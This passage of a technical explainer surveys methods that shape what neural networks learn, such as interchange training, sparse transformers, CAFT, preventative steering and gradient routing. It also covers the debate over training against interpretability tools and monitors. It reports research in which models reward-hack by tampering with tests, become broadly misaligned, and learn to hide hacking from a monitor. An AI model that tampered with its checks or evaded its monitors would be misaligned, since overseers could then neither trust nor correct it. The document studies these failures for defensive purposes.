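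A single update on the swap above fixes all six. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the output is σ(−0.05) − 1 = −0.5125. A learning rate of 0.1 then reproduces the paper's new weights: 0.45 rises to 0.5012, 0.5 to 0.5512, the constant from −1 to −0.9488, and the output's weights on H₁ and H₂ from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The table shows the four combinations for which the target is true.

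| Input that supplies H₁ | Input that supplies H₂ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

The two weights of 0.05 have not changed, so H₁ still responds slightly to x₂. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore doesn't mean that H₁ holds only V₁. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs, every swap has the same effect in the network as in the causal model.

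The shifts that made fixed probes fail do not lower the loss here. Suppose training adds 4 to H₁ on every input and subtracts 4 from the constant in the original network. The inserted value then shifts by the same amount as the value it replaces, so every swap gives the same output and the same loss as before.

But the loss constrains only the swapped neurons, and others may still influence the output. *InterpBench* (2024) trained 85 small transformers to contain known circuits, and also required that swapping activations outside the circuit leave the output unchanged. All 85 reached 100% on both measures on validation data.

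### What the swaps taught three networks

In one experiment by Geiger and colleagues, a network received four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network had to output. Some digits never appeared in some positions during training (for example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3), and the test used those missing combinations. The causal model identifies each digit separately, then uses the top-left digit to select which of the others to output.

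| Training | Correct answers, test | Interchange accuracy, training | Interchange accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Linear classifiers must read each digit | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Extra images with swapped digits | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, same position only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Interchange, between positions | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Interchange between positions, plus classifiers | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

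Making the digits readable by linear classifiers had no effect by itself. Interchange training also had no effect when it swapped activations only between matching positions, although the causal model then fitted the training images almost perfectly. Swaps between different positions can insert the activations for a top-left 2 into the top-right position, where no training image has a 2. The successful networks had therefore already been trained on activations for the missing combinations. Swapping digits in the images does something similar and came within about three points of interchange training alone.

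The two methods differed more clearly on a language task. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Extra training examples produced nearly perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%, as long as the assigned neurons were in layer 6 or later. Networks can therefore behave the same way whether or not they follow the causal model.

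The developer also has to choose suitable neurons. In the digit experiment, each group had to lie directly above its part of the image, and groups closer to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different assignments of neurons can give different results.

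### Architectures meant to make circuits readable

Nobody can write down a causal model for everything a language model does, but a developer can prescribe the form of the mechanism and let training determine its content. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small transformers on Python code with most weights held at zero. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest entries in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer entries as training goes on, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections.

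The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 with the rest of the network held at its average activation. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct one of two answers a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models whose weights are mostly nonzero) with the same pretraining loss.

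The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head carries the quote type to the end of the string. Deleting only the circuits severely damaged the network's performance on the tasks.

A model's circuit for closing nested lists also predicted its mistakes. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

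Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still reports that sparse models need much more computing power and are difficult to scale.

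Circuit size is also only a proxy for how well a circuit can be understood. Some nodes still have several functions, and each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret, even though the team had picked them because they seemed simple. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some further evidence that sparse models are easier to interpret, finding that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights have explanations of their own, far more than in dense models.

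To learn about dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

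An earlier attempt changed only one formula. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted each neuron to respond to one recognisable concept, so they gave the neurons at Anthropic's models a new activation function:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the activation function multiplies each number by its share. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). In blinded tests, the proportion of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60% with this activation function, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

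On its own, SoLU made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. But LayerNorm gives the same result for x/4 as for x, so it can restore a spread-out signal to full strength just after the point where the researchers read the neurons. They found evidence that this was happening. Some features had become clearer while others had apparently become harder to read. Indeed,

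LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · eˣ)

so the division inside softmax changes the activations that researchers inspect but has no effect on the model's output. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU a net gain, because they could understand more neurons than before.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A developer who cannot specify the right mechanism may still know that a certain input should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised a network's input gradient, which measures how much its prediction would change if each input number changed slightly. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, their loss is

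prediction loss + λ · Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n. Aₙd is 1 if a person has marked input d as irrelevant to that example, and 0 otherwise.

One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade identified the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. With ordinary training, the network reached 55% accuracy on the test images. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on images without patches.

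Training recomputes the input gradient from the current weights at every step, so it can't go out of date as a fixed probe can. However, it describes only how the network responds to small changes around the training examples. The patches came in ten shades, one per digit, so a network could ignore slight changes to each shade and still tell the ten apart. The recovery on random patches suggests that the network didn't do this.

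Ross and colleagues also built a set of tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Both rules fit the training data equally well, but networks trained normally always learned the corner rule. Penalising a network for relying on the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. Fifty annotated images, 0.2% of the data, were enough to do this when every training batch included some of them.

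### One network, many explanations

A single trained network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate values.

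The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. The researchers found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm. In a larger set of networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one such assignment.

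Choosing the simplest explanation may still leave more than one. In their later work on the dead salmon problem, Méloux and colleagues describe a model with two minimal explanations that a symmetry of the model turns into each other. The problem grew with network size in the XOR study, where the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

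So far, each intermediate value has corresponded to a group of neurons. Researchers often relax this by applying a reversible map φ, such as a rotation, to a layer's activations, swapping values in the new coordinates, and mapping the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

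*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of how a map can supply a step that a system never computes. The task is to compare two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. One algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, then checks whether B₁ = B₂. Another system computes B₁ and the final answer D directly from all four objects, without computing B₂. But B₂ is true exactly when B₁ = D, so a map can construct B₂ from B₁ and D. With that map, the second system counts as implementing the first algorithm.

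In experiments that went beyond their theorem, Sutter and colleagues tried to fit an algorithm to Pythia models with random weights. The algorithm was for a task like the earlier one with John and Mary. The models could not do the task, but a flexible φ still gave 100% interchange accuracy.

This problem affects interchange training less, because the developer fixes the assignment and changes the network, whereas the theorem concerns a fixed network and an unlimited choice of maps. The developer regains some of that freedom by trying many assignments or by training φ along with the network. Even with a fixed assignment and a loss of zero, another algorithm may fit equally well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where a network represents each value.

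Two explanations that agree on every available swap may still disagree about new inputs or about the network after more training.

### Restricted maps and unseen swaps

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a contrived map gives a researcher real control over a network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs and after further learning. That calls for maps that follow how the network itself encodes information. For a network trained on the task with two pairs, rotating one layer's activations was enough to reveal the algorithm.

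Results from Sutter and colleagues partly support this reply. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible maps fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. A flexible map failed on sentences with names absent from its training data, so held-out swaps revealed a failure that the original test had missed.

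Neither check is decisive. Sutter and colleagues favour linear maps in this case but could not find a formal justification for them, and some networks encode information in ways that no linear map can capture. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

Training a network on more tasks may also narrow the choice of explanations. In the XOR study, training one network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of valid explanations, although the effect levelled off after four functions. Some differences between the remaining explanations may not matter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups together assignments that lead to the same interpretation, so two researchers who locate the same algorithm in different neurons can still agree about what the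 network does.

### What further training can change

Some of these descriptions hold by construction. In a weight-sparse transformer, the limit on nonzero weights holds under any loss and any data, as long as training keeps zeroing the smaller weights. Without that step, the first fine-tuning update can make many of the zero weights nonzero. The circuit for closing strings can change even while the limit holds, because new training can give its neurons and connections other roles. Similarly, fine-tuning leaves the SoLU formula in place but may change the concept that a neuron responds to.

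Interchange training enforces the causal model only through a term in the loss, so later training that drops the term can change the mechanism. The network in the first example answered every input correctly while getting six swaps wrong, so later training could bring back such errors without producing any wrong answers. Even if later training keeps the term, the description is at most structural relative to objectives that include it, and only for the kinds of swap that training covers.

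A developer can check this with held-out swaps. If 1,000 random swaps produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.3% for swaps of that kind, but it may be much higher for others. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to follow written commands on a grid, combining interchange training with classifiers that read the intermediate values. On test commands with new combinations of object properties, 71–75% of swaps gave exactly the action sequence that the causal model predicted. That share fell to 8% when the commands required action sequences longer than any in training.

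## Using interpretation to limit what a network learns

Interchange training requires a developer to write down the right steps in advance. Often a developer knows only that a model will learn something unwanted from the training data along with the task. Goodfire gives the example of texts that contain basic arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. Under a plan it calls intentional design, the company wants to use interpretability to see what a model would learn from each example and then let it learn only part of that.

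To find out what one text would teach, Goodfire runs a sparse autoencoder on the model and gives each feature the score

average over tokens of a · (d · g)

where a is the feature's activation on a token, d is its direction and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. A score far from zero marks a feature that the update would noticeably strengthen or weaken. In the pirate example these included features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic. Unlike a penalty, this method gives the network no score to lower. The description only determines which parts of the gradient reach the weights.

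Goodfire says that projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails, because any other direction that makes the pirate words more probable still lowers the loss. Its principle is therefore not to fight gradient descent. Goodfire says that some algorithms can teach the arithmetic without the pirate speech, but its essay doesn't describe them. The essay names three published methods among its inspirations: concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering and gradient routing.

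### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The developer finds a direction v, of length 1, for the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces a layer's activations h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v

and afterwards stops doing so, which makes the direction available again. If h is (3, 5) and v is (1, 0), later layers receive (0, 5), and they would receive the same thing whatever the first number was. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches earlier layers has no component along v either. Nothing pushes the earlier weights to write the concept along v, and the later weights cannot learn to read it there.

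The main test is emergent misalignment, the effect described earlier in which bad advice in one domain made a model malicious in others. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with its own method on a 32-billion-parameter coding model that learned to write insecure code. CAFT took its directions from either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, or a sparse autoencoder. The misalignment column leaves out incoherent answers. The last column measures the narrow skill that the data teach, on which the original model scored 39.9%.

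| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Code with a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
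| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With PCA, CAFT removed about seven eighths of the misalignment and kept 83% of the rise in vulnerable code. With the autoencoder, it removed only 40% of the misalignment. These figures measure behaviour, not whether v still read or controlled the concept once v was available again. It might well have, since training put no direct pressure along v at that layer. But the weights in earlier layers changed for other reasons, which could have altered the reading.

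### Projecting the gradient instead

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that removing a direction from the activations also removes whatever the original model used it for. Their method, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and changes only the gradient:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, with low-rank updates.
2. For each updated weight matrix, find the pair of directions, u for the output and q for the input, that accounts for the largest part of the change.
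3. Discard the copy and fine-tune the original model again, replacing the gradient G of each matrix with G − (uᵀGq)uqᵀ.

The method needs no labels for the unwanted trait. It assumes that the trait pushes the weights in much the same way on every example, while a varied task pushes them in many different ways, so the trait dominates the largest component.

The researchers also projected out a fixed direction computed from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned. Misalignment was 0.6% after one epoch (a full pass through the data) but 3.3% after two, nearly as high as with no intervention. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the return to new directions for the same persona, as Goodfire's warning would predict. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero for three epochs. The test had 800 answers, so the true rate is probably below 0.4%. Projection therefore doesn't always fail quickly. It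 may last longer when it removes the change that training made than when it removes a direction that a researcher has labelled.

GRASP did less well in two smaller tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It cut the misalignment caused by bad medical advice from 2.7% to 0.5%. In the other test, the researchers trained the model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. But the quality of the model's financial advice, scored out of 5, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP. The original model was better on both measures, so this test provides little evidence about whether GRASP can protect a useful skill.

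The researchers checked that the projection worked. In one model from the medical test, the share of the weight change that lay along the chosen pairs was on average 49 times smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning. This confirms that training did not use the blocked route, but it doesn't show whether those directions could still be used to read or control the trait.

### Adding the unwanted direction during training

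Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the opposite of CAFT. It uses a persona vector, a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed one by having a model answer the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one:

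e = average h under the evil prompt − average h under the helpful prompt

During fine-tuning, the developer replaces h with h + αe, where α sets the strength, and stops adding the vector afterwards.

Suppose a model starts with a trait at level 0, and the training text is most probable when the trait is at level 3. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the weights' own contribution to 3. If the vector supplies 3 during training, the weights' contribution stays at 0, and the trait returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies 5, fine-tuning lowers the weights' contribution to −2, so the finished model has less of the trait than the original.

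Chen and Arditi (2025) found a similar overshoot in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary medical data, which does not induce sycophancy or hallucination, and steering lowered both traits from their original levels to about zero.

Kaczér and colleagues tested the method on the same model with four datasets of subtly harmful answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, first on general questions and then in the domain of the training data. Each figure comes from a single run.

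| Training data | General, ordinary | General, steered | In domain, ordinary | In domain, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering cut general misalignment by about 97% on average. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it learned much less of the bad legal advice. This is probably because giving bad advice overlaps with the evil persona, so the vector supplied much of that behavior during training, and that part disappeared when the researchers removed the vector.

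Steering did little harm when the task was unrelated to the trait. Models learned arithmetic with redefined operators about as well as before, and accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%. Chen and Arditi's test of learning new facts fell in between, because stating an unfamiliar fact resembles making one up. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on 1,000 recent facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. With enough steering to keep hallucination at its original level, accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model instead, to reach the same level of hallucination, left accuracy at 37%.

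Adding the evil vector during reinforcement learning kept Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from improving on school mathematics problems. Training without the vector raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the vector, accuracy stayed at 66% for α = 1 and fell to 38% for α = 5. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, so a vector that distorts those answers may also degrade its training data.

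Steering with a persona vector can also affect behaviour other than the trait it is named after. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination. Even at the strongest steering setting, hallucination scores remained between 70% and 95%, which might be because they steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. But on one safety test, the share of harmful requests that the models complied with fell from 61% to 22%, from 72% to 4% and from 91% to 6%. General knowledge scores barely changed, so this drop could not be detected from them. Much of the drop may have come from restoring refusals that fine-tuning on these data had weakened. With a sycophancy vector the changes were smaller, and results improved on some safety tests but worsened on others.

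The main results of Kaczér and colleagues, the follow-up by Chen and Arditi, and the audit by Tang and colleagues do not cover whether the vector could still be used to measure its trait after training. This should be checked because the weights could compensate for the vector by subtracting a constant multiple of e from every activation. The common shift described earlier would then remain after the developer removed the vector, and a monitor that reads e would need a new threshold.

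### Confining updates to chosen parameters

Gradient routing requires labelled examples rather than a direction. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set aside part of a network in advance and control which examples can update which part. Let F be the weights set aside for the unwanted behaviour and R the rest. In the simplest version, with learning rate η, an example with loss L changes them by

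ΔF = −η · ∂L/∂F

ΔR = −η · m · ∂L/∂R

where m is 0 if someone has labelled the example as unwanted and 1 otherwise. Both parts take part in every prediction. After training, the developer deletes F and, if the method has worked, the behaviour goes with it.

The developer in effect chooses where the network will represent a concept, then trains the network to represent it there. Cloud and colleagues tested this in a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient through only one entry of the activation vector in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that entry made the model write about California, so the entry did control the concept as intended. The entry was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed to it.

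They also tested what could be read from a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other. They then trained a new decoder on the second half, and it could reconstruct only 5–9. Training a new decoder, like retraining a probe, is a stricter test than running an old one.

### Why missed examples do less damage

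A developer who can label unwanted examples could leave them out of training, but routing should work better when some of them are unlabelled, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose F contributes f to a prediction and R contributes r, the correct value for unwanted examples is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − f − r)². If training on labelled examples has already raised f to 0.9, the error on an unlabelled one is only 0.1. The two parts correct this error equally, so r rises from 0 to 0.05. If the developer had discarded the labelled examples instead, R would have had to supply the whole prediction, and r would have risen to 1.

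In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model still learns from unlabelled data. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, routing the Spanish ones to a separate set of parameters but leaving a fifth of them (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After those parameters were deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled Spanish text had mostly updated the parameters set aside for Spanish, as expected from absorption. In a larger test, they used the method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. This took 5–6% more computing power for the same general performance. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, compared with 13 million after a standard method for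 removing knowledge from a finished model.

Deletion can also damage the rest of the network. When Cloud and colleagues removed virology from a model with 700 million parameters, its loss on general text rose by 1.94, more than its loss on virology text did. Brief further training reversed nearly all of the increase on general text. After they also retrained the model on two virology texts, its loss was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on general text.

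### Routing reward hacks

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to decide which of a model's parameters to update during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it could earn the reward by tampering with the test or the problem. The monitor detected only one of three kinds of tampering. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model dropped that kind and used another in about 26% of its attempts. When they instead let flagged attempts update only a set of extra parameters, the model tampered in up to 38% of attempts during training, but in almost none after they deleted those parameters. The model then also solved an untampered version of the puzzles about 16 percentage points more often than before training. Preventative steering reduced tampering but did not eliminate it.

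The monitor's verdict did not affect the reward, so the model gained no extra reward from hacks that the monitor missed. Smaller experiments with a 135-million-parameter model support this. Before deletion, the routed models kept using both detectable and undetectable hacks, whereas penalised models used undetectable ones almost exclusively. The monitor therefore stayed informative about the model during training.

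The 8-billion-parameter experiment is weaker evidence about removing hacks that the monitor misses, because those hacks never became common. The model was already earning the reward with hacks that the monitor recognised. In the small experiments, both kinds occurred and deletion suppressed both, although Ward and colleagues had also penalised some flagged attempts. They say the method could fail if the model only hacks and never practises the real task, if useful skills end up in the deleted parameters, or if undetected hacks have too little in common with detected ones. In their own exploratory runs, they also found little sign of the separation between gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

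### When the network can do without the concept

These methods work best when the network can fit the data about as well without learning the concept. A model can write insecure code without a malicious persona, so CAFT can block the persona and leave most of the skill. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. Ordinary training therefore tends to reach the general solution first, but a modest obstacle can make the narrow one easier to learn. The effect of a penalty also depends on which solution is easier to learn.

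In Goodfire's example, every text is in pirate speech, so a model that doesn't produce it fits the data badly. If a developer only blocks the pirate direction, the loss stays high and training keeps pushing the network toward other ways of producing pirate speech. Preventative steering and gradient routing can remove that pressure. With steering, the added vector makes the pirate words probable, so the weights don't have to change to do so. With routing, the network learns pirate speech in parameters that the developer will delete. If this explanation is right, an unwanted trait should be easiest to keep out when the wanted skill doesn't depend on it, which fits the contrast between insecure code and legal advice in the results of Kaczér and colleagues.

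### Components that nobody has labelled

Critics of Goodfire's plan reply that choosing among the parts of a gradient works only if researchers know all the parts and interpret them correctly. Otherwise, they argue, the training pressure shifts to components that nobody has labelled or fully understood, and the network learns the unwanted lesson in a form that researchers can't interpret with the available tools.

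A rough calculation shows why a small gap in the labels could matter. For a small step of gradient descent, the fall in the loss is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Suppose the labelled pirate features account for 90% of the squared length of the part of the gradient that teaches pirate speech. Removing them leaves 10%, so at first the model learns pirate speech at a tenth of the usual speed, and longer training can make up the difference. This is consistent with the experiment by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, in which the labelled direction held for one epoch but not for two.

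The objection is strongest against blocking a concept that the data require. It is weaker when there is little pressure left to learn the concept, as when a steering vector already supplies the trait. But the vector has to supply everything the data reward, and the audit by Tang and colleagues suggests that a vector's name can be a poor guide to what it supplies. Gradient routing doesn't need labelled components, but its unlabelled examples must have enough in common with the labelled ones.

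Labels can also go out of date during training, as feature names did between base and chat models. Goodfire calls this drift perhaps its most challenging problem, since a developer who relied on an old label would block the wrong lesson. Goodfire says that training has not so far circumvented some of its methods, citing its hallucination study, which scored outputs on a frozen copy. But that study tested a reward, not the selection of parts of a gradient. In an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company acknowledged that its techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

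## Whether to keep some interpretability tools out of training

Some critics would object to Goodfire's plan even if researchers could label every component correctly. A developer who has used an interpretability tool to train a network may no longer be able to use that tool to check the result, and for a property like deception there may be no other check.

### The rule against training on the tools

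Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about catastrophic risk from AI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". He wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly gives a model better thoughts and partly makes its bad thoughts harder to detect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule in March 2025 in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Suppose a model produces an output X by some method M, and researchers examine M with a technique T. Mowshowitz says developers should train only on X, because they need T to detect misbehavior and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

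Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI's experiment with a penalty on written reasoning. Early in that training, the penalty made the model more capable without increasing its hacking, but later the model began to hide its hacking. He argues that hacking less is an easier solution to find than fooling the monitor, so a model that gets caught learns to hack less at first and learns to fool the monitor only after much more training.

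By that account, a little training on T could be harmless. But Mowshowitz thinks the safe amount is very small and that every use of the tool, however indirect, adds to the pressure. For example, if a monitor reveals a loophole in a training environment and the developers close it, the model can still learn the hacks that the monitor missed. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

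The probe experiments suggest that the safe amount of training against a probe varies a lot. After 50 steps of training against a harmfulness probe, a fresh probe worked about as well as before, while Elazar and Goldberg's 50 passes through the data made an author's race much harder to read.

### Nanda's defence and Schoen's reply

Nanda argued in February 2026 that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its written reasoning, and hardly anyone trains on its internals. He saw no fundamental reason to draw the line there, and thought the right place depended on facts nobody had yet established.

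He also saw possible benefits. Internals might show whether a model did something for the right reasons, or behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. A developer can hardly specify these things by looking at outputs.

Nanda thought the strongest objection was the loss of a test, but he doubted that interpretability was yet good enough to serve as one. He trusted no existing lie detector, and thought that probes for detecting misuse were the only clearly important use of model internals so far. The use of probes has since widened somewhat. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, so a developer now has more to lose if training breaks a probe.

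*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, quotes at length a comment by Bronson Schoen replying to Nanda. Schoen considers it essential to have a detector that training has not affected. A developer who trains on behaviour can still examine its earlier causes, first the written reasoning and then the internals, but after training on the internals there is no earlier cause left to examine.

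Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, which can fail separately. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and if one concept becomes unreadable, others may still be readable.

They also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen expects developers to adopt any technique that helps with capabilities or deployment unless somebody has already shown that it makes a model hide things. Nanda thinks that outsiders could easily test for this, but that critics would also have to show that the technique fails at its purpose or that the tool it breaks was useful.

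### What a passed test implies

The earlier example with 100 models comes from Matt MacDermott's *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. He calls training against a detector "doomed" but thinks it is a good idea to validate with it, to decide which models to keep.

As a slightly different example, suppose 10% of models are honest and always pass a test, and 10% of dishonest models also pass. Out of 100 models, 10 honest and 9 dishonest ones pass, so a model that passes has a 53% chance of being honest. Now suppose the developer trains against the test, and 90% of dishonest models learn to pass it.

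| Use of the test | Honest models | Dishonest models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation only | 10% | 10% | 19% | 53% |
| Training, honesty unchanged | 10% | 90% | 91% | 11% |
| Training, more models honest | 60% | 90% | 96% | 62.5% |

In the second row, the test has become almost worthless and the developer has gained nothing. In the third, the test is just as worthless, but the models that pass are better than under validation, because the training that ruined the test also made most models honest.

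Bayes' rule gives the break-even point. In terms of odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of honest models that pass / share of dishonest models that pass)

Training cuts the ratio in brackets ninefold, from 10 to 1.11. To make up for this, the pre-test odds that a model is honest must rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. Training on this test is therefore worthwhile only if it makes more than half of the models honest.

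*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, makes this argument in general form and explains why training might raise the share of honest models so much. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake the test and its values may not yet be fixed, so pressure to pass could make it more honest. The same pressure might only teach a more capable model to fake the test.

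According to the reply, a developer who uses the test only for validation needs 5.3 runs on average to get a model that passes, compared with about one if the developer trains on it. At the post's hypothetical $10 billion per run, using the test only for validation would cost $53 billion instead of about $10 billion.

But the developer cannot use this test to tell the second row from the third, because nearly every model passes in both. A developer who trains on the test is relying on training to make models honest, and needs another tool to check whether it did.

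### How repeated testing wears out a tool

Keeping a tool out of the loss and the reward does not fully protect it. In the first row of the table, a pass implies 53% no matter how many models the developer discards, but only if each new model is an independent draw and is tested once.

Suppose instead that the developer fine-tunes any model that fails and tests it again. Suppose also that fine-tuning never makes a dishonest model honest, and that each new version of a dishonest model has an independent 10% chance of passing.

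| Tests allowed | Dishonest models that eventually pass | Chance that a passing model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 53% |
| 5 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% |
| 22 | 90% | 11% |

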